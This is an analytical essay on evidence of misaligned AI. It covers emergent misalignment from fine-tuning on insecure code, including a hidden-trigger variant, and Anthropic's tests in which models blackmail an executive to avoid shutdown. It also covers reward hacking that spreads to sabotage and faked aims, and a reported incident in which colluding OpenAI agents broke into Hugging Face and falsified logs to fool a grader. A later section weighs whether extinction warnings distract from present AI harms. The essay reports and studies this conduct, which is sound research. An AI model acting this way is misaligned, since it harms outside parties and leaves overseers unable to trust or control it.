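Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can test current models for early signs of malice or indifference. Since 2025, their experiments have found signs of both. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, and people still disagree about what it showed.

### Flawed code and hostile answers

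The best evidence about malice comes from an experiment that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples contained opinions about people or AI.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model about other topics, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On the eight questions they had picked for their main test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, including misalignment rates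 of up to 50% for a newer model. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

Fine-tuning on flawed code apparently led to hostile answers only when the training examples hid the flaws from users who trusted them. Models gave almost no hostile answers when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same flawed code requested for a computer security class. The effect also differed from a general willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model that the team had trained to comply did so far more often than the flawed-code model but seldom produced hostile answers unprompted.

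In another version, the answers contained flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The resulting model sounded hostile when the marker was present and normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A network that has learned to continue human writing can write as a kind doctor or a villain, and developers train it to write as a helpful assistant. An example with invented numbers shows how flawed code could undo that training. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the writer of the answers is helpful rather than malicious, and that a malicious writer is three times as likely to supply flawed code without a warning. Ten such answers multiply the odds of malice by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the odds about 59 to 1 that the writer is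 malicious. If the user had asked for flawed code for a class, both writers would have supplied it, so the odds would not have changed. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, but training changes it in ways that make the examples less surprising, and a change of character does that for all 6,000 examples at once.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation inside the models. They separated a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned. They also produced the effect with other kinds of training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning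 a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

The change is broad but uneven. A model may answer one question viciously and the next normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning could help predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. This suggests that the fine-tuning partly brings out something already in the model. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned more broadly, but found no good example.

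These results make the malice scenario less fanciful. Training produced at least hostile talk by accident, whereas hostility to humans had seemed to require someone to build it in. But hostile talk is much weaker evidence of danger than a fixed aim would be. Most of the answers were harmless even on the questions chosen for the test, and an aim that a few hundred examples can remove isn't very robust. The experiments also complicate the hopeful view of Barnett and colleagues that models absorb human norms from human writing. Models probably do, but they may also absorb the behavior of the villains in that writing, many of whom are robots.

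### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's June 2025 tests come closer to the indifference scenario, because the models had something to gain by harming a person. In the best-known test, a model runs the email system of a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

Anthropic ran this test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Before acting, many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, and then that it was the best way to avoid being shut down.

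The researchers varied the story to find out what caused this. Some models misbehaved when threatened with replacement, even if their goal was safe. Some also misbehaved when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even if nobody threatened to replace them. Without either condition, the models hardly ever misbehaved. Telling them not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but didn't stop it. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this pattern, since the models did harm mostly when it served a goal.

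An obvious objection is that Anthropic contrived the scenario. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, but this one contained a threat and a secret, and the scenario ruled out gentler responses. A model trained on thrillers can predict how such a story continues. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use.

One result is weak evidence against the objection that the model is only acting out a story. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If the model were only acting, we might expect the reverse, though what a model writes about its beliefs isn't a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour. The result also suggests a problem for testing, since a model may behave better when it can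 tell that it is being tested.

Anthropic has since reported that its models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 of October 2025 onwards, no longer commit blackmail in this test. That is progress, and it gives some support to the view that developers will correct such faults as they find them. It is weaker evidence about the models' general motives, because the scenario has been famous since 2025 and a newer model may recognise it. Training against blackmail may also remove it while leaving other ways of pursuing the same goal.

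### From cheating to sabotage

Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad examples. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking, which happens in ordinary training without anyone intending it, could lead to similar problems.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a test report success when the program doesn't work. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point, its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment got worse, although the researchers had never rewarded it for anything in those tests.

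The researchers asked the model to help code a research project on detecting reward hacking. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage the work by writing a detector that would perform badly. When they asked the model about its goals, in about half the trials its private reasoning involved pretending to have better aims than it had. After standard training on human approval, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in some programming tasks.

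Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked better. The model went on cheating, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the explanation about characters, because a model that is allowed to cheat can learn to do so without learning to play somebody dishonest. The result also resembles what happened in the version of Betley's experiment that mentioned a class on computer security.

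The study is limited evidence about real products, because Anthropic supplied the documents about cheating and picked tasks that rewarded it. But it does bear on both scenarios. Reward hacking looks like a clear case of indifference, since the system does whatever scores well. Here it led to sabotage and deceit that look more like malice, so indifference and malice may be harder to separate in a trained network than in theory.

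### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI measured how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents problems from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

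OpenAI later invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

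The trouble began with agents that had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its problems can't be solved through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. One stuck agent posted a request for help, and others answered.

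Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got each flag, so they didn't submit the flags. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool this grader. Hoping to find records of earlier tests, they broke into several of Hugging Face's systems and took a limited amount of private data.

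OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scoring worked, which was a bigger motive than stealing solutions. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

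| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of past attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

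The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, so the smaller differences mean little. But the conclusion would change only if the figure of 97 were badly wrong.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI also found agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and others that objected to particular tactics. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

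At least 20% of the agents considered tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false entries. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automatic grader rather than people. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments among the false entries, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had other reasons for caution. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they agreed that any important omission would be described. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. This used around $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model sometimes accepted the attackers' account uncritically, and the investigators aren't confident that they would have noticed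 if it had lied.

### A sign of worse to come

Some observers see these events as early misalignment of the kind the standard argument predicts. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called them "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, but stressed that this was her own opinion and not METR's. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), she expects extremely rapid advances over the following six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He thought readers would have dismissed the events as too neat if someone had published them as a story, and he called them exactly what people had predicted, on several levels at once.

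The agents did things that match the argument, and nobody had told them to. They sought passwords and computing resources because these would help with almost anything they might try next. They also evaded restrictions and tried to interfere with their own evaluation.

The agents also cooperated in ways that would make no sense for an agent interested only in its own score. Some ruined their own chances to learn something for the rest. Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But many of these agents already thought they had failed, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one risky experiment dropped its own attempt when it calculated that the experiment might keep it from passing. OpenAI had also trained some of its models to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew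 out of that training. A "collective" that arose from a habit of teamwork would be less sinister than one with ambitions of its own, though perhaps no easier to stop.

Mowshowitz's claim that people had predicted this should carry somewhat less weight, because almost everyone in the field expected reward hacking. The attack is better evidence for a narrower claim, that once models had the skill, they would do serious and unauthorised harm to outsiders in pursuit of a score. Fewer people had expected that to happen by 2026.

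### A failure of security

Others blame the company. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI had set aside basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having autonomy or intent, because that excuses the company and makes the product look powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the lesson was in the self-serving hype, which was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies. She wrote this a week after OpenAI's announcement, before either of the August reports came out.

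OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later repeated the test with the model running under the public version's instructions and software, attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system, which it hadn't switched on for these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled the resulting outage in July didn't realise what the agents had been doing, so OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests.

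Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security experts that this was mainly a failure of control, and that known methods would have prevented it. But they don't think the problem of controlling AI agents is solved, and they expect it to stay manageable only if companies invest in it as the agents improve. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify specific dangers and defend against each one, and they regard hacking as urgent because agents can carry it out from start to finish on their own.

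The essay admits three mistakes in the original account of AI as a normal technology. That account gave too little weight to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before deployment. It overestimated how reliably companies would take basic precautions. It also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how fast it could advance in a field such as hacking.

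The second of these admissions weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position the most. They had relied on companies to limit what AI controls because carelessness would cost those companies money. One of the richest and most experienced AI companies was careless anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their expectation of gradual change has held up. The agents' behaviour came to light while they were still incompetent at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change, and say this will test how useful their framework is.

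The point about serious harm is fair. The point about hiding is weaker, because the agents in the cases METR examined were trying to deceive a grader, not the people in charge. We can infer little from their clumsiness about how well they would hide from people if they tried. OpenAI also didn't discover them through close supervision, and agents that drew less attention might have carried on for longer. Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) notes that the company first caught them because they overloaded an internal service, and that the alert on 19 July came eleven days after the second round began. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion by then.

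### The pursuit of a test score

There is also a more mundane explanation of the agents' aims. OpenAI says reward hacking was a main cause of their behavior. The agents had learned to look for ways to score well and seldom gave up, and the test gave some of them no honest way to succeed. In pursuit of a high score, they attacked another company to satisfy a rule that didn't exist.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, likewise rejects talk of rebellion. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the systems have no intent or independent goals, and he compared them to a toy that a child might choke on. He said OpenAI had run one program many times in parallel, which the public imagines as a thousand criminals. He too accuses the company of incompetence and negligence, and he thinks AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as hostile aliens are to land tomorrow.

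Kaplan is right that a thousand copies aren't a thousand independent recruits, but that isn't necessarily reassuring. The investigators noticed that agents could often understand one another's cryptic messages at once, possibly because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. His claim that it is "completely false" to say the agents broke out is harder to accept. The test environment was badly designed, but the agents got out by finding faults that nobody had known about.

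The deflationary account, that the agents were only trying to get a pass, is probably the most accurate description of their motive. It counts strongly against malice, and the two reports contain hardly any evidence that the agents were trying to hurt anybody. But it doesn't count against indifference, because the agents still did harm in pursuit of a narrow aim, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does in making paperclips.

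The machine in the story aims to make as many paperclips as possible for ever, whereas these agents aimed for a single result, and their work ended once they submitted an answer. Such a limited goal should give little reason to seek power, but it makes a system safe only if the system can tell when it has achieved the goal. These agents had considerable reason to seek power because they couldn't reach the goal honestly and couldn't be certain that cheating had worked.

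### How to tell the explanations apart

Weak security mostly explains why the agents could attack Hugging Face, while the other two explanations mostly concern the aims that led them to try. The most useful evidence would therefore be a record of what the same agents do in a properly secured test. If they still try to attack and fail, the company has contained the problem without removing it. If they don't try, something about the original set-up must have produced the behaviour.

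The instructions and software in OpenAI's public version reduced how often the model attempted a break-in by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that its inclinations depend heavily on the setting. But rare events still happen when companies run enough agents. If 5% of agents would attempt a break-in without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.05%, or ten agents out of 20,000.

If the agents were only trying to pass, they should stop once they have passed. Researchers could tell an agent halfway through that it has already passed and see whether it keeps collecting passwords. They could also give it an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Nearly all of the discussion concerned unsolved problems, which suggests that many agents would use it. An agent that kept gathering access with nothing left to gain would be much better evidence of a wider aim.

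It also helps to know how widespread the behaviour is. In Cognitive Revolution's discussion, Prakash Narayanan asked whether this was misalignment or a dumb model working down a list of options until it reached "cheat". The researcher Adam Gleave answered that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 incidents across 122 evaluations. However, those evaluations were hacking tests, in which a model may reasonably treat breaking rules as part of the job.

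Evidence from other kinds of work is therefore more informative. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were apparently doing timed lookup tasks and used the wiki to share answers. OpenAI has also said that agents cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. The article quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who studies AI agents' abilities and motives, as saying that this suggests deeper roots. He compares it to a boy copying in every class. The article also mentions comparable incidents with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so lax security at OpenAI can't be the full explanation.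 All of these incidents fit a general habit of cheating and don't require a plan that continues after the test.

The best evidence would come from training. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, snooping around the test environment was rewarded and became more common. METR wants investigators to be able to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models themselves in similar situations, search the training data for earlier incidents, and retrain a model without particular parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

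The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but as a result nobody has publicly reported running the most informative experiments on the model most responsible.

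### From these models to a superintelligence

Even a complete explanation of July's attack would not show what a superintelligence would aim for. None of these systems could have taken over, so none has faced the most important choice, which is whether to do so. A system that cannot take over could have almost any aim and still behave well. The paperclip machine that does honest work until its chances improve would look better in a test than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A system that misbehaves in ways that are easy to catch may also be too crude to have a lasting aim.

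It is also unclear what these tests measure. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time in one version of a story and almost never in another. Some copies of one model refused to attack Hugging Face while other copies organised the attack. Perhaps such models don't have settled aims, only a large collection of habits and characters that different situations bring out. If so, there are no settled aims yet to extrapolate from. More training on long tasks could make their aims more consistent, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether the resulting aims would be helpful.

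Findings about training may apply to superintelligence better than findings about particular models do. Rewarding a result can teach a system to cheat, and a system that learns to cheat can also become deceptive. Companies that build much more capable systems by the same methods should expect the same problems unless they find better remedies. But a superintelligence might come from different methods, and remedies that work on present models might fail on a system able to recognise them.

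This sort of evidence may also become harder to collect. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, wrote that he had no strong reason to think the AI agents helping him would sabotage the work. He doesn't expect to be able to say the same about future agents.

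## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

The *distraction argument* holds that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from the harms AI already does. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Someone can want governments to deal with deepfakes and fraud first without accepting the distraction argument, which also involves blaming people who worry about extinction.

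*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes two possibilities. The money and attention available for AI's effects on society may be fixed, in which case every dollar spent on extinction risk is a dollar less for present harms. Or alarm about extinction may increase the total, and some of the increase may go to present harms. Suppose funders spend $100 million, half of it on present harms, and alarm then raises the total to $150 million but cuts the present-harms share to 40%. Work on present harms now gets $60 million, $10 million more than before, though its advocates can truthfully say that their share has shrunk.

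In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract people from present harms. For instance, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction multiplied. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both.

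Some critics argue that warnings of extinction make the public care less about AI's present harms, draw money away from addressing them, and lead legislatures to neglect them. "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk: A Philosophical Analysis" concludes that this argument is largely unsupported, though it accepts that there may be some distraction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so readers may want to check the evidence for themselves.

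### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which read nothing, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

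The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
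| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Chance is a plausible explanation, because the result narrowly missed significance and the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, found no such effect. Hoes doesn't seem to have been looking for a result that favoured the people who warn of extinction. In her post announcing the findings, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces, she called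 the scenarios "sci-fi doom".

The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because each person read only five headlines. Respondents could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas editors have to choose what to put on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

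Two other studies fit the Zurich result. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about the dangers that concern AI safety researchers showed more support for dealing with present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that extinction has never mobilised the public for long, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

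### Where the money goes

People who work on extinction do have much more philanthropic money than people who work on present harms. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants, add up to roughly $550 million given by the main donors to AI safety in 2025 and roughly $1.8 billion that they expect to give in 2026. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the numbers are guesses, and some grants may be counted twice.

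The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations. The foundations will spend $500 million over five years in fields that include work, democracy and education, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the safety donors plan for 2026. The coalition's first pooled grants came to just over $18 million, but $10 million of that had yet to be awarded, pending an open call for applicants, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

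The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because police forces, regulators and universities also spend on fraud, abuse imagery and discrimination, and nobody seems to have added up that spending. The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, counts AI's effect on young people as part of that work.

A large imbalance could also exist without any crowding out. Crowding out occurs only if the safety donors would otherwise have given their money to work on present harms, which seems unlikely for most of it. As the *AI safety funder bulletin* observes, the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence has brought in few new ones. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If it gave less to AI safety, the money would probably go to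 its work on global health before any campaign against facial recognition. Häggström also cites an early study which found that work on present harms gained both money and attention during the rest of 2023, after that spring's warnings, though too much else was happening to show why.

Crowding out is more likely with public money, since a ministry may have a single budget for AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. But the two camps are competing over a very small part of what people spend on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, at $500 billion over four years. At that rate, Stargate would spend the bulletin's total of $1.8 billion in about five days.

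Inside AI companies, safety research competes mainly with the companies' own products. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from serving paying customers or from research into more capable models. In its model, it should come from that research once the research uses more than 64% of the computing budget. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. The paper doesn't consider taking computing power from work on present harms.

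Critics have a better case when they argue that warnings of extinction draw people away from work on present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports their complaint that the safety camp is better at recruiting students and at placing sympathisers in influential jobs. It adds that some researchers lost their jobs for raising present harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. A student who joins an alignment team can't spend the same years studying discrimination, and surveys of public opinion wouldn't detect that loss.

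### What legislatures passed

California is a useful test because it has legislated on both kinds of danger. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of extinction crowded out present harms. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and AB 621, which strengthens the law against pornographic deepfakes.

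Newsom vetoed two other bills the same day. One would have restricted children's use of chatbots much more tightly, and the other would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. He said the first might amount to a ban on children using chatbots and the second was too broad, and neither objection concerned extinction.

The European Union shows a similar pattern. Its AI Act has placed duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2026 an amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. But the law also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready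 and to reduce the burden on business.

So both places acted on deepfakes while regulating frontier models, and worker protections fared worst in both. The US Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate imagery, but no law on extinction risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a House of Lords report in Britain said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The Lords report did not rule out catastrophe, however.

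The best example for the view that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms is Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming before habitat loss. This explains the choice, but heads of government still spent time on existential risk that they could have spent on other subjects. A list of laws can't show what legislatures would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it does show that the warnings haven't stopped them from acting on present harms.

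### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many critics also distrust the people giving the warnings. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, responded to Coxon's resignation by asking whether the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is heading. Bender has suggested that rich people dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone.

An essay in The Contrarian explains how the companies might benefit. Awe attracts investors, and a slowdown might give some companies time to increase their profits before they go public. Superintelligence also works as an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on blame until nobody is held responsible. Like Heidy Khlaaf, the essay complains that talk of the agents' autonomy excuses OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face. It accepts that there are plenty of true believers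 and that the attack showed the technology is dangerous. It also welcomes one effect of the latest alarm, which is that more lawmakers now take regulation seriously.

People are tempted to use AI as an accountability sink, but the law can still hold them liable. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the damage it does, however carefully he locked the cage, because everyone knows that tigers act on their own. Likewise, if AI agents are unpredictable, that is a reason for stricter liability.

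Some people who warn of extinction have made sacrifices to do so. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Companies have made sacrifices too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A month later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. These decisions are weaker evidence of sincerity than the resignations, since a purely selfish company might also be careful after its agents had broken into somebody else's systems.

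AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's catastrophic-risk bill, a year after the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on AI Risk. Anthropic endorsed a later California bill, SB 53, in 2025. That August, OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. National rules can benefit a large company if they replace many state laws or burden smaller rivals more.

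The record supports the charge of hype somewhat better than the charge of seeking favourable regulation. A company that wanted regulation to shut out competitors would hardly have fought the California bill, though one that wanted to sound important and stay unregulated might well have. Even so, hype would be an odd strategy by the standards of other industries. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening people about AI invites regulation of today's systems.

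Corporate interest can also favour the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted full attention on present problems and dismissed the predictions as speculative, which was convenient for a company racing to build more powerful models. Researchers who depend on safety grants also have an interest in the danger being taken seriously. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July attack, gets money from Coefficient Giving (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

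These motives don't show whether the warnings are true. A man who sells burglar alarms and says there have been six burglaries on a street has a reason to lie, but the police records will show whether he did. His motive matters only to people who have nothing but his word. If he would say the same on any street, his claim is no evidence at all, and a company's unsupported claim that its next model could end the world deserves about as little weight. But outsiders can examine the arguments about goals and training without trusting anyone.

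### What a small risk is worth

Even if warnings of extinction draw some attention or resources away from present harms, the tradeoff could be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. That comes to 80 million expected deaths, so a research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average. Someone who puts the chance at 0.001% would expect the same programme to save 80.

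Suppose the same money could save 1,000 lives for certain, perhaps by protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. The last column shows how much of the extinction risk the research would have to remove to match that.

| Credence in extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved by removing a thousandth of the risk | Share to remove to match 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
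| 1% | 80 million | 80,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 80 | 1 in 80 |

At a 1% credence, the research has to remove only one part in 80,000 of the risk, but its funders would have to guess whether it had. The research might also increase the risk, since techniques that make a model follow instructions make it easier to sell, and the sales pay for more capable models. If the programme is 60% likely to remove a thousandth of the risk and 40% likely to add a thousandth, its expected benefit is 16,000 lives, compared with 80,000 if it were certain to remove a thousandth.

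More money may also achieve less than the money already spent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that staff time is the main limit on the organisation's impact. Another donor's $100 million might therefore do little until someone has time to decide how to use it.

The calculation counts only deaths, which favours work on extinction. It leaves out Robert Williams's wrongful arrest and most frauds, because nobody died from them. People who care about justice may also deny that a small chance of saving strangers can outweigh a wrong that the police are doing to a particular person now.

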